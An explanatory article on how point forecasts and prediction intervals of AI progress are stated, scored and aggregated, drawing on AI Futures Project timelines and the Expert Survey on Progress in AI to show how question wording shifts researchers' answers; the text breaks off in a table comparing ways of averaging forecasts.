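# Interval forecasts and point estimates of AI progress

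## What point forecasts and ranges state, and how each is scored

Forecasts of AI progress predict when AI systems will reach some ability, or how well they will do on some measurement by a given date. A forecaster can give a single number, called a point forecast, or a prediction interval, which consists of a lower bound, an upper bound and the probability that the outcome will fall between them. Surveys of AI researchers, forecasting tournaments, trend models and language models produce both formats, and the same belief can look quite different in each.

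In April 2025, Lifland and Jurkovic estimated in *Timelines Forecast* when the leading AI company would first have a "superhuman coder", an AI system that can do any coding task the company's best engineer does, much faster and more cheaply. Lifland's point forecast was 2030, and the range, given 80% probability, was 2026 to some year after 2050.

Lifland's median of 2030 meant a 50% chance that a superhuman coder would arrive by then and a 50% chance that it would arrive later or never. The median alone doesn't show how uncertain Lifland was, since someone nearly certain of a date between 2029 and 2031 could have given the same number. Lifland's range put the chance of arrival before its lower bound at only about 10%, and the chance of no superhuman coder by the end of 2050 at 10% or more.

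For both versions, Lifland and Jurkovic assumed no large catastrophe, no slowdown imposed by governments or by the companies themselves, and no major supply chain disruption. In mid-2026 the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group Lifland belongs to, clarified that its forecasts assume progress goes as fast as is technically feasible. If a law slows the field and the milestone arrives after the range ends, the range hasn't strictly missed, though it will appear to have.

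In the same update, one forecaster gave a 60% chance of an "Automated Coder" by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035. An Automated Coder is an AI that the leading company would rather keep than its human software engineers. A probability attached to a date gives a quantile, so January 2030 is this forecaster's 60% quantile. Surveys ask both for the probability by a given date and for the date at a given probability, and researchers' answers differ between the two.

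### Median, mean and most likely year

Beliefs about arrival dates usually have a long right tail, because a milestone can't arrive before today but can slip by decades. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project also expect growth in computing power and human labour to slow in later years, which spreads the late part of the distribution over more years.

A single-number forecast is ambiguous when the distribution has a long right tail. Lifland and Jurkovic divide the path to a superhuman coder into a series of gaps, including the time needed to make a capable system cheap and fast enough. Lifland's 80% range for this gap was 1 to 48 months, on a lognormal distribution (the logarithm of the time follows a bell curve). This distribution's most likely value is about three weeks, its median is about seven months, and its mean is nearly 22 months. All three correctly summarize the same belief, although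 the mean is about thirty times the most likely value.

The median has some practical advantages here. Plotting the same belief against the logarithm of time moves its peak from three weeks to seven months but leaves the median unchanged. If the forecaster gives any probability to "never", the mean arrival date doesn't exist, but the median does as long as that probability is less than half.

The superhuman coder forecast had the same split. Lifland's median was 2030, but 2027 was among the most likely years in every model, and the accompanying scenario, *AI 2027*, had the milestone arrive that year. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, from January 2026, lists the modal year and the median separately, after several newspapers had compared an old mode with newer medians. It also lists the date the model gives when every input is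 set to its median. That date sometimes differs a lot from the median of the simulations, because the medians of skewed steps don't add up to the median of the total.

Scoring makes the ambiguity worse. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, simulated a highly volatile asset price and three forecasters. The "statistician" knew the true process and always gave the correct mean, the "optimist" always answered 5, and the "pessimist" always answered 0.05. The statistician won easily on squared error, but the pessimist came out slightly ahead on absolute error, 0.96 against 0.97, and the optimist beat both on relative error. The rankings differ because each error measure has its own best answer. The mean minimises expected squared error and the median minimises expected absolute error, and in this simulation the median was less than half the mean. Gneiting recommends telling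 forecasters in advance either which summary to report or which score will apply, and a request for a "best guess" specifies neither.

### Four quantities that people draw as a range

A chart of AI forecasts with a shaded band, or a sentence with two years in it, can be showing any of four things.

A belief interval describes one person's uncertainty about an outcome. Lifland's range of 2026 to after 2050 is one example. Another is in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, which gives the blog author's estimate of the time between AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields. The estimate is a 25% chance that this takes under 1 year, 50% under 4 and 75% under 10. The middle half of that belief runs from 1 to 10 years and extends further above the median than below it.

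The spread of opinion describes how much people differ from one another. *Timelines Forecast* gives three headline medians for the arrival of the superhuman coder: 2028 from Jurkovic, 2030 from Lifland and 2033 from three professional forecasters at the company FutureSearch. None of them put 80% probability on the years 2028 to 2033. Jurkovic's 80% range, the narrowest of the three, ran from 2026 to 2040. People can agree closely on a median while each remains very unsure, and they can also disagree widely while each is confident.

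AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends separating disagreement among respondents from their combined forecast when summarising the organisation's surveys of AI researchers. It recommends showing disagreement as the central 50% of responses, and the combined forecast as two points on a distribution: a 20% chance that full automation becomes feasible by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103.

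Sampling error concerns the average of a group. Suppose 100 researchers each give a median year for an AI milestone, and their answers have a standard deviation of 20 years. The standard error of the average is 20/√100, or 2 years, so a 95% confidence interval extends about 4 years either way. With 10,000 researchers it would extend about 5 months. The interval describes how much the average might differ if the survey had sampled other researchers from the same population. A larger sample doesn't reduce any researcher's uncertainty about AI, and there is no particular reason to expect the milestone to fall inside the interval.

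Measurement error concerns a quantity that exists today, such as a current AI model's time horizon. The research organisation METR defines this as the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes with a given success rate. Testing on a finite set of tasks gives only a rough estimate, so a band around it shows uncertainty about the model's present ability. Lifland and Jurkovic started one of their forecasting models from a time horizon of 15 minutes, entered as a point estimate with no band. Elsewhere they drew an 80% band around a projected benchmark score. That band reflected only their doubt about the highest possible score, and they warned that it was "not meant to represent an epistemic state", a caveat missing from most charts.

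A range predicts where the outcome will fall only if it is a belief interval, or if it comes from a combined distribution or model and someone offers it as a forecast. The rest of this section covers these ranges.

### Coverage, calibration and sharpness

Coverage is the share of outcomes that fell inside a forecaster's ranges. A forecaster is calibrated when stated probabilities agree with how often things happen, which for ranges means coverage equal to the stated level: 80% ranges should catch about 80% of outcomes. Sharpness is the narrowness of the ranges. (In Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, written for users of the forecasting website, "coverage" has an unrelated meaning, the share of a question's lifetime during which a forecaster had a prediction standing.)

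Qin and Andriushchenko (2026), in *QuantSightBench*, asked 11 language models for 90% ranges on 1,000 numerical questions about future events. The best model's ranges contained the true value 79.1% of the time, so they were too narrow for 90% confidence. They also note that a model could easily reach 100% coverage, the share of ranges that contain the true value, by always answering "between minus infinity and infinity."

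For that reason statisticians look at coverage and width together. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, describe calibration as a property of the forecasts and outcomes together, and sharpness as a property of the forecasts alone. They say forecasters should aim for the sharpest forecast that is still calibrated. In one of their simulations, a signal appears in each round and the outcome scatters around it. One forecaster sees the signal, while another ignores it and always issues the long-run distribution of outcomes. Both pass the usual calibration check, and both would show 80% coverage for their 80% ranges. But the informed forecaster's ranges are about 2.6 units wide and the other's about 3.6, and only this difference in width reflects the first forecaster's extra information.

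A lone point forecast can be scored only by its error. If a forecaster predicts 2030 and the milestone arrives in 2028, the error is two years. One can't check the forecast's calibration, because it includes no probability to compare with a frequency. If a forecaster declares many point forecasts to be medians, one can make a weak check of whether about half the outcomes land above them, but the medians don't specify how far above. A single range is only slightly more informative to score. The outcome falls inside or outside it, and even a well-calibrated 80% range misses one time in five, so one miss is weak evidence of poor calibration.

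How many ranges does it take? If a calibrated forecaster gives 20 independent 80% ranges, the number of hits follows a binomial distribution, where the chance of exactly k hits is

C(20, k) × 0.8^k × 0.2^(20 − k)

and C(20, k) counts the ways of choosing which k ranges hit. The expected number is 16, but exactly 16 turns up only about 22% of the time. Twelve or fewer hits occur about 3% of the time, so a forecaster with 12 has a problem, or has been unlucky in a way that should happen about once in thirty tries. The check is much weaker at catching bad forecasters. Someone whose "80%" ranges really contain the outcome 60% of the time will still score 13 or more hits about 42% of the time, and 13 isn't enough to convict anybody. With 1,000 questions, as in *QuantSightBench*, chance moves the coverage of calibrated 90% ranges by only about one percentage point, and a shortfall of eleven points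 is far outside that.

This arithmetic assumes the forecasts are independent, which AI forecasts often aren't. Twenty ranges for twenty benchmark scores at the end of the same year all depend on whether strong new models came out that year. If they did, the ranges can miss together, so the twenty may provide about as much evidence as a handful of unrelated ones.

### The interval score and the quantile loss

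The interval score combines width and misses in one number, and lower is better. Let l and u be the lower and upper bounds, y the outcome, and α the probability that the forecaster leaves outside the range, so 0.2 for an 80% range. In slightly rearranged form, the score that Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, set out for COVID-19 forecasts is

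interval score = (u − l) + (2/α) × max(l − y, 0) + (2/α) × max(y − u, 0)

The score penalizes every range for its width, whether or not the range contains the outcome. If the outcome falls outside, the score adds a penalty equal to the distance from the outcome to the nearer bound, multiplied by 2/α, where α is one minus the stated confidence. The multiplier rises with confidence, from 10 for an 80% range to 20 for 90% and 40 for 95%.

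In an invented example, two forecasters predict the time horizon of the best AI model a year from now. One gives an 80% range of 3 to 9 hours, and the other gives a point forecast of 5 hours. To put both on one scale, we can treat the point forecast as an 80% range with both bounds at 5 hours.

| Outcome (hours) | Range of 3 to 9 hours | Point forecast of 5 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 + 10 × 1 = 16 | 10 × 3 = 30 |
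| 5.5 | 6 | 10 × 0.5 = 5 |
| 8 | 6 | 10 × 3 = 30 |
| 16 | 6 + 10 × 7 = 76 | 10 × 11 = 110 |

The point forecast scores better than the range only if the outcome is between 4.4 and 5.6 hours. Even then, it scores better by at most 6 points, the width of the range.

This comparison is arguably unfair to the point forecast, since a forecaster who says "5 hours" never claimed 80% confidence in exactly 5. Bracher and colleagues describe a gentler comparison, the weighted interval score, which averages the absolute error of the median with the scores of one or more ranges. For a point forecast alone, it reduces to the absolute error. If the range above has a median of 5 and is scored with their standard weights, an outcome of 16 gives the range a penalty of 8.7 and the point a penalty of 11. An outcome of 5.5 gives penalties of 0.57 and 0.5, so the order is the same as in the table for both outcomes.

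Underneath both scores is the quantile loss, also known as pinball loss. For a forecast q of the quantile at level τ it is

quantile loss = τ × max(y − q, 0) + (1 − τ) × max(q − y, 0)

For the 90% quantile, the loss is 0.9 for each hour the outcome is above the forecast and 0.1 for each hour it is below. The interval score is the sum of the losses at the two bounds, multiplied by 2/α. In the example, an outcome of 16 hours gives a loss of 0.9 × 7 = 6.3 at the upper bound and 0.1 × 13 = 1.3 at the lower bound, and ten times their sum is again 76. For the median, both penalties are 0.5 per hour, so the loss is half the absolute error.

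*Evaluating infectious disease forecasts with allocation scoring rules* (2023) derives the lopsided penalty from a planning problem. If each unit of preparation costs C and each unit of unmet need costs L, the right amount to prepare is the quantile at level 1 − C/L. If L is ten times C, that is the 90% quantile, which a median forecast does not give.

AI quantities can grow by doubling, so the same error can matter a lot or very little. A miss of 7 hours is large when time horizons are a few minutes but trivial when they are months. Qin and Andriushchenko had the same problem with questions whose answers ran from fractions to hundreds of thousands, so they took logarithms of the bounds and the outcome before scoring. On a log scale, a range of 3 to 9 hours has the same width as one of 30 to 90. In the example, an outcome of 16 hours gives the range a penalty of 6.9 and the point forecast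 a penalty of 11.6.

Two other scores need a full probability distribution. The log score, which Metaculus uses for its questions, is the natural logarithm of the probability, or probability density, that the forecaster gave to what happened. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) adds up, over all possible values, the squared gap between the forecast's cumulative probability and a step function that jumps from 0 to 1 at the outcome.

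The log score and the distance-based scores can rank forecasts differently when the outcome is far from all of them. Bracher and colleagues compare two forecasts of a case count, one with an expected value of 60 and a wide spread, the other with an expected value of 80 and a narrower spread. The outcome is 190. The wide forecast gets the better log score because it gave 190 slightly more probability, but the narrow one gets the better weighted interval score because its quantiles were closer to 190. Which ranking is more useful depends on the purpose; for a hospital planning its beds, the narrow forecast was more help.

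Papers differ on whether a higher or lower score is better, so readers should check this before comparing published scores. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), an influential 2007 paper by Gneiting and Raftery treated higher scores as better, while most of the more recent literature treats lower scores as better.

### Why a proper score rewards an honest range

A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. A plausible rule can be improper. Metaculus gives the example of a rule that scores forecasters by the probability they gave to whatever happened. If the question is whether a fair die will land on six, the honest answer of 17% scores 0.72 on average, but an answer of 5% scores 0.80, so the rule rewards exaggeration. Under the log score, the honest 17% averages −0.45, which is better than −0.54 for 5% and −0.51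 for 30%.

Coverage is also a bad scoring rule, because a forecaster can get exactly 80% coverage over ten questions by giving eight ranges wide enough to contain any outcome and two that are sure to miss.

The interval score prevents this. Suppose the forecaster in the example raises the upper bound of 9 hours by a small amount d. The extra width adds d to the score, but the penalty falls by 10 × d if the outcome is above the new bound. Raising the bound therefore improves the expected score if the forecaster believes there is more than a 10% chance of an outcome above it, and lowering it does so if the chance is less than 10%. The best upper bound is the forecaster's own 90% quantile, and by the same reasoning the best lower bound is the 10% quantile. A forecaster who sees a 25% chance of an outcome above 9 hours but reports 9 anyway, perhaps to look decisive, expects to score about 1.5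 points worse for each of the first few hours they leave out.

Proper scores give forecasters a reason to report their true beliefs, but those beliefs can still be wrong. An honest forecaster who is badly overconfident will report narrow ranges and score poorly. Nane and Cooke (2024) stress this distinction in *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data*, a study of 6,761 expert forecasts with known answers. They found that CRPS penalizes poor statistical accuracy less than the Classical Model does, the latter being an established method for weighting experts by their past performance. The reason is that CRPS is insensitive to location bias, the tendency to place forecasts consistently too high or too low. A panel whose AI forecasts are always several years late could therefore still earn a respectable CRPS, so it makes sense to report coverage and the direction of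 the misses alongside the score.

A proper scoring rule can also stop being proper when scores are averaged over time. Metaculus averages a forecaster's score over the life of a question, and questions such as "will this happen before 2030?" can resolve early only if the answer is yes. A forecaster could therefore say 99% at the start and switch to an honest forecast later. In Metaculus's worked example, about the chance of being fired within a year, this strategy has an expected score of 68 points, compared with 36 for honest forecasting, if scoring stops when the question resolves. Metaculus instead counts the remaining days as zeros, which gives honest forecasting 56 points and the other strategy 48. Questions about when AI will reach a milestone very often have this form.

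## How the wording of survey questions changes researchers' answers

In the twentieth century, people who predicted human-level AI usually named one year. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed a collection of dated predictions in 2012 and reduced each to a single date so that they could compare them.

Surveys of AI researchers removed the ambiguity of a single date by attaching probabilities to dates. Seth Baum and colleagues ran such a survey in 2009. In 2012 and 2013, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked for the years by which there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of "high-level machine intelligence". The 50% year is a respondent's median, and the 10% and 90% years mark the ends of an 80% range. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom 2025, first published in 2016) reported a median answer of 50% around 2040 to 2050 and 90% by 2075. By January 2015, AI Impacts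 knew of twelve surveys on the timing of human-level AI.

Müller and Bostrom used HLMI to mean AI that can do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person, but later surveys changed the definition. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, asked about machines that can collectively do almost all economically relevant tasks. AI Impacts' surveys set a much harder milestone, machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, reports AI Impacts' results under Müller and Bostrom's "most human professions" definition, so a reader would take those dates as forecasts of an easier milestone.

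### How the Expert Survey on Progress in AI works

AI Impacts runs the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI). Katja Grace led it in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, with almost identical questions each time. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) describes the 2023 round in detail.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports a survey of people who had published in 2022 at six leading AI venues. The survey team collected about 21,800 names and found working email addresses for 18,459. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, to avoid attracting people with strong views on AI risk. A pilot showed that a $50 reward raised the response rate, so the team offered it to everyone. In total, 2,778 people (15%) answered at least one question.

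Grace and colleagues then randomly assigned half the respondents to fixed-probabilities questions, which asked how many years it would take for a milestone to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half got fixed-years questions, which asked how likely the milestone was to be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. Each person kept the same format for the whole survey. For HLMI alone, the longest period was 40 years instead of 50, a mistake from an earlier round that the team kept so that rounds would stay comparable.

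In both formats, a respondent gives three year-probability pairs, such as "20 years, 50%". These are points on a cumulative probability curve, so in principle the two formats measure the same belief. For the headline forecast, Grace and colleagues fit a smooth curve to each person's three points and average the curves.

A separate random split determined which milestone each respondent was asked about. In 2023, 1,714 people answered about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and 774 about "full automation of labour" (FAOL). AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) defines FAOL as the point when, for any occupation, machines could be built to do it better and more cheaply than human workers. Both questions include instructions to ignore aspects of work where being human is an advantage in itself, such as jury service, and to "think feasibility, not adoption".

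### Asking for years or for probabilities

The median answers from 2023, which AI Impacts published before any curve fitting, differ a lot between the two formats.

| Milestone | People who named years | People who gave probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 10% in 5 years, 50% in 20, 90% in 50 | 10% in 10 years, 30% in 20, 50% in 40 |
| FAOL | 10% in 40 years, 50% in 70, 90% in 100 | 0% in 10 years, 2% in 20, 10% in 50 |

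Researchers were randomly asked either to name years or to give probabilities, so the two groups should hold nearly the same beliefs on average. The median researcher who named years put the chance of HLMI by 2043 at 50%. The median researcher who gave probabilities put it at only 30%, and reached 50% at 2063. Counting from 2023, asking for probabilities instead of years doubled the time to both a 10% and a 50% chance of HLMI.

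The fitted and averaged curves show the same doubling, with the 50% year 17 years away for people who named years and 34 years away for people who gave probabilities. Grace and colleagues had already found this effect in 2016, and Grace (2022), in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, reported 29 years with the first wording and 46 with the second.

Between 2022 and 2023 the forecast fell by 12 years in both formats, from 29 years to 17 in one and from 46 to 34 in the other, so the gap between them stayed at 17 years. The format seems to shift the forecast by a fairly constant amount, while researchers' change of mind after ChatGPT shows up equally in both.

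The effect also appears with less remote milestones. ESPAI asks when machines could do the job of a retail salesperson, which is among the most concrete questions of this kind. About 85% of the people who named years gave 2043 or earlier as the date by which the chance would reach 50%. Among people who gave probabilities, the median chance by 2043 was only 50%.

Nobody knows which format gives better forecasts, and Grace and colleagues weight them equally. Todd (2026) found in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that AI experts' forecasts for the 18 months to October 2026 were too slow, which might favour the format that gives earlier dates. But a format could get the median right and still give ranges that are far too narrow.

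### Asking about tasks or about occupations

The choice of milestone matters even more than the choice of format. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people should be able to do every occupation too. FAOL should therefore come no later than HLMI, or only slightly later if combining tasks into a job is itself hard. But among respondents who gave probabilities, the median chance within 20 years was 30% for HLMI and 2% for FAOL.

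No individual contradicted themselves, because nobody answered both questions. The inconsistency exists only between two random samples of the same population, and it has appeared in every round that Grace and colleagues compare:

| Round | HLMI, 10% chance | HLMI, 50% chance | FAOL, 10% chance | FAOL, 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025 | 2061 | 2036 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2029 | 2060 | 2050 | 2164 |
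| 2023 | 2027 | 2047 | 2037 | 2116 |

The 2023 medians of 2047 and 2116 are 69 years apart, but the 10% dates are only ten years apart. The two groups therefore disagree less about how soon full automation could come than about how long it might take.

The date 2116 is also less reliable than it looks. Respondents who gave probabilities for FAOL were asked about dates no later than 2073, and their median probability for 2073 was 10%. For most of them, the date with a 50% chance comes from extending the fitted curve far past the dates they were asked about. The HLMI date has less of this problem because the median respondent gave a 50% chance for the last date on the form.

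The 2023 survey gave a third way to estimate when AI will reach human-level performance. Grace and colleagues asked respondents how much of the distance to that level their own area had covered since they started working in it. If an area covered a fifth of the distance in five years, the other four fifths would take 20 more years at the same speed. The journal version of the paper, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, gives the median result as 19 years, much closer to the 24 years from asking about HLMI directly than to the 93 years for FAOL. By the respondents' own account, 19 years is probably too long, because the calculation ignores acceleration and 60% of them said progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the field.

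### Why the answers move

One possible explanation is anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to drift towards numbers they have just seen. The strongest evidence for it comes from a related topic, the risk of human extinction from AI. Ezra Karger and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute asked college graduates about this risk, and gave some of them example odds of other rare events. Grace and colleagues report that the two ways of asking produced answers nearly six orders of magnitude apart. AI researchers are more used to numbers, so the effect on them may be weaker.

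Anchoring can't fully explain the ESPAI answers, though. The HLMI and FAOL questions both asked for probabilities at 10 and 20 years, but the answers were 10% and 30% for HLMI and 0% and 2% for FAOL. If people had simply spread their probabilities across the dates on the form, the two sets of answers would have been similar. Testing whether the dates have a partial effect would take a survey that randomly varies them, for example by showing some people 10, 20 and 40 years and others 20, 50 and 100. ESPAI showed the same dates to everyone who gave probabilities for the same milestone.

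The question "how many years until a 90% chance?" may also affect answers by assuming there is such a year. Someone who thinks the milestone may never happen can easily type 60% on a fixed-years form, but on a fixed-probabilities form has to write "never" or "infinity". Grace and colleagues recorded these answers as 100 million years. The average answer for a 90% chance of FAOL is about a million years, so only about 1% of respondents can have written "never". It's hard to believe that so few AI researchers doubted that every occupation would become automatable. Some doubters probably wrote a large round number instead, such as 100 or 500 years, which would make their beliefs look more definite than they are.

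Rounding is easy to see in the data. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports that in 2016 the median answers for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of full automation of labor (FAOL) were 50, 100 and 200 years. When most answers sit on a few round numbers, a small change in opinion can make the median jump from one to the next. Grace suspected this had happened in 2022, when the median chance of human extinction from AI was 5%, but the median for extinction because humans fail to control AI was 10%. The second event is a special case of the first, so it can't be more likely. But the 2023 survey, with several times as many respondents, produced the same medians, and the averages were in the same wrong order, 16.2% and 19.4%. Rounding may have exaggerated the difference between the medians without creating it.

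Rounding explains even less of the difference between 20 and 40 years for HLMI. For rounding to produce it, the two halves of the sample would have to round in opposite directions. The averaged curves show the same doubling, and they depend much less on where the median falls.

Differences in how people understand the milestone might explain the gap between HLMI and FAOL. They can't explain the difference between the two formats, where the milestone has identical wording. Grace and colleagues list several differences between the milestone questions:

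- Only the HLMI question tells people to assume that science continues without major disruption.
- Only the FAOL group first dates the automation of four occupations (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher), and then names an occupation likely to be among the last to go.
- In question testing, some people seemed to think of physical work for occupations but not for tasks, or to read FAOL as requiring that employers actually adopt the machines.

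If the medians are people's true beliefs, expected disruption to science is unlikely to explain the whole gap. The medians were a 30% chance of full automation in 20 years if science continues undisturbed, and a 2% chance overall. For disruption alone to explain this, respondents would have to give science only about a one in fifteen chance of continuing undisturbed, and very few researchers can have been that pessimistic.

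The answers also give little support to the physical-work reading, because researchers were mostly thinking of jobs like their own. When they named an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, the most common category was computer and mathematical work, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77 and healthcare practitioners with 56.

The warm-up questions look like a better explanation, although no round has tested them separately. Full automation requires automating even the last occupation. Respondents who have just named the hardest job they can think of have that job in mind when estimating a date for full automation, while HLMI respondents may picture a generally capable machine and not look for exceptions. People may also read FAOL in more than one way. In AI Impacts' reanalysis, the probabilities that the fitted curves give for FAOL by 2080 and 2100 fall into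 two large clusters, one near 0% and one near 100%. HLMI has no such split. Two readings of the question would produce this pattern, but so would a real division of opinion about jobs.

The remaining explanation is that many researchers don't have a settled belief about the question, and work out an answer from whatever its wording brings to mind. AI Impacts allows for this in its reanalysis, noting that some would call expert opinion here "undefined or unstable". Several results are consistent with this explanation. Only 7.6% of respondents in 2023 said they had thought "a great deal" about when HLMI would arrive. About 7% of all participants (196 people) gave at least one set of answers in which the probability of an event having happened went down over time, which is impossible. 44% thought they disagreed "not much" with the typical AI researcher about HLMI, although the middle 70% of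 answers for when HLMI would have an even chance of arriving ranged from 7 to 50 years.

Zhang and colleagues resurveyed people who had answered the 2016 ESPAI and matched 49 of them with their answers from three years before. The group's combined date for a 50% chance of HLMI moved from 2062 to 2076, but with so few people this shift could easily be random.

The answers are still consistent in some ways. The combined HLMI date hardly moved between 2016 and 2022, from 2061 to 2060, and in all three rounds researchers with undergraduate degrees from Asia expected HLMI sooner than those with undergraduate degrees from North America. Researchers seem to have a rough sense of whether human-level AI is near or far, and of whether it has become nearer. They then have to convert that sense into a year, and the year they give depends on the question. This explanation fits the evidence better than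 any of the others alone, though anchoring and the warm-up questions may well be what distorts the conversion.

### What a range means when rewording moves it

In 2023, respondents who named years gave, at the median, an 80% range of 5 to 50 years for HLMI (2028 to 2073) and 40 to 100 years for FAOL (2063 to 2123). The two ranges overlap by only ten years, although the events should be nearly the same.

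Suppose that machines become able to do all tasks and all jobs in 2045. The HLMI range contains that year, so its interval score is its width, 45. The FAOL range misses by 18 years and scores 60 + 10 × 18 = 240. Both ranges came from the same population of researchers, so whether AI researchers are well calibrated about full automation depends on which question they were asked.

Question format affects interval forecasts less than point estimates. People who gave probabilities reached an even chance of HLMI at 40 years, which is inside the 5-to-50-year range from people who named years. A reader who sees only the median of 20 years can't tell that it could have been 40 with the other format.

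The narrowest bands on the published charts show only sampling error. Grace and colleagues draw a 95% confidence interval around the average curve. It was narrower in 2023 than in 2022 because the sample was larger, although respondents' predictions had not converged. A larger sample does not remove the effect of question format, which moves the HLMI average by 17 years.

One response is to report the results for each wording separately, as answers to different questions. Grace and colleagues do this for HLMI and FAOL but merge the two question formats. AI Impacts points out that this is inconsistent, because anyone who objects to combining different wordings should also object to merging the formats. Its reanalysis combines everything, with equal weight on tasks and occupations, and gives a 20%-to-80% range of 2048 to 2103.

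The combined range reflects the effect of wording better, because it is wide enough to cover much of the disagreement between the questions. But its position depends on which questions the survey included. Adding the extrapolation question, with its median of 19 years, would shift the range earlier, and adding another question about jobs would shift it later. The questions are weighted equally by convention, without evidence that each wording yields equally accurate forecasts.

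A fixed wording works much better for following opinion over time. The 12-year drop between 2022 and 2023 appeared in both formats, so either one alone would have been enough to measure it.

### Surveys since 2023

AI Impacts has since reported on the fourth ESPAI round, from 2024, in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*. It kept the format, including all the question wordings, because earlier rounds showed how sensitive the answers are to them, according to its October 2025 *FAQ*. Since the questions are nearly unchanged, their wording mostly doesn't undermine the finding that researchers now expect advanced AI sooner, but any particular year in the results still depends on the question asked.

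A 2025 survey by O'Donovan and colleagues had 53% more respondents than the 2023 ESPAI. Grace, who has an obvious stake in the comparison, notes in the FAQ that only 4% of the people O'Donovan's team contacted responded, and that the team excluded 20% of completed surveys. Forecasts can depend on who responds as well as on how the questions are worded. In the 2023 ESPAI, people in Asia were somewhat less likely than average to respond, and respondents with an undergraduate degree from Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than other respondents.

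*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) used ESPAI's two formats in a survey about whether AI will have experiences of its own. In one part, AI researchers guessed what other AI researchers would answer. Among those who guessed a year, the median was about 2050, but the average was 2074 because a few named very distant dates. Those who guessed a probability had to answer between 0% and 100%, and half of their answers were between 20% and 60%. The format therefore also affects which summary is safe to use, since a few extreme answers can make an average of years nearly meaningless but distort an average of probabilities much less.

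In its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which began in 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute includes some questions that don't require experts to give a year or a probability for full automation. In one of them, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, experts compared AI's effects by 2040 with those of earlier technologies, and the median expert chose "technology of the century". This question avoids the problem of defining HLMI, but the answer is hard to check or to turn into a date.

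More than half of respondents to the newest survey of AI researchers favour slowing or stopping frontier AI development, according to Sandle's November report, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (2026). In the 2023 ESPAI, only about 35% preferred slower progress. Researchers may have become more worried, but some of the difference could come from the wording. ESPAI asked which speed of global progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future, and it offered no option to stop. Only repeating one of the questions would show how much of the difference comes from the wording.

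## Turning many answers into one forecast

To reach the 2023 ESPAI date of 2047 for HLMI, Grace and colleagues first fitted a curve to each researcher's three answers. They then took the mean of the curves' probabilities for each year and found the year in which that mean reaches 50%. The published range depends much more on the method of combining the curves than on the type of curve.

### Fitting a curve to three answers

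The raw answers are hard to combine or compare because they come in two formats, cover different periods for HLMI and FAOL, and count from a different date in each round. For example, "in 20 years" meant 2036 in the first round and 2043 in the third. Fitting a distribution to each person's answers gives the survey team what it needs to combine or compare them, which is a probability from every person for every year.

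Grace and colleagues used the gamma distribution, which describes waiting times and has a long right tail. It has two parameters, shape and scale. Changing the scale multiplies every date by the same factor, so the ratios between dates depend only on the shape. Once the distribution matches a respondent's 10% and 50% dates, its 90% date is fixed, whatever the respondent said about it.

The median answers for FAOL in 2016 were 50, 100 and 200 years for the 10%, 50% and 90% dates. A gamma distribution whose 50% date is twice its 10% date has a shape of about 4.5, and its 90% date is only 1.76 times its 50% date. The curve through 50 and 100 years therefore reaches 90% at 176 years and gives 95% at 200, which is a mild misfit. The misfit is worse for a respondent who answers 10, 20 and 100 years. The gamma curve through the first two answers reaches 90% at 35 years and gives more than 99.999%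 by year 100, where the respondent gave 90%.

Grace and colleagues chose each curve's two parameters to minimise the squared gaps between the fitted and stated probabilities. Tom Adamczewski checked these fits in the 2024 reanalysis for AI Impacts. The worst curves matched two of the points but missed the 10% or the 90% point. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Squared error penalises this about as much as a gap between 50% and 60%, although the fit cuts the chance of taking longer than 150 years from one in ten to one in 5,000. Adamczewski judged the fits extremely poor for more than 15% of the answers.

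Adamczewski then replaced the gamma with flexible curves that pass through all three points exactly, and the combined forecast barely changed. Several other families of curves made little difference either. Adamczewski doesn't fully understand why the effect is so small, but averaging explains much of it. If 15% of the curves are ten points too high in some year and none are too low, the average is only 1.5 points too high. The bad fits also go wrong in different years, and most of the other fits are acceptable. The gamma therefore has little effect on the group forecast, but raw answers are better for scoring individual researchers' ranges.

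### Averaging probabilities, averaging years and taking medians

In an invented example, Ana is sure that a milestone will arrive between 2030 and 2040 and considers every date in that range equally likely. Ben believes the same about 2040 to 2080. Two obvious ways to average their forecasts are to pick a year and average the probabilities they give for the milestone arriving by then, or to pick a probability and average the years by which their forecasts reach it.

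| Forecast | 10% year | 50% year | 90% year | Width of 80% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2031 | 2035 | 2039 | 8 years |
| Ben | 2044 | 2060 | 2076 | 32 years |
| Average of their probabilities | 2032 | 2040 | 2072 | 40 years |
| Average of their years | 2037.5 | 2047.5 | 2057.5 | 20 years |

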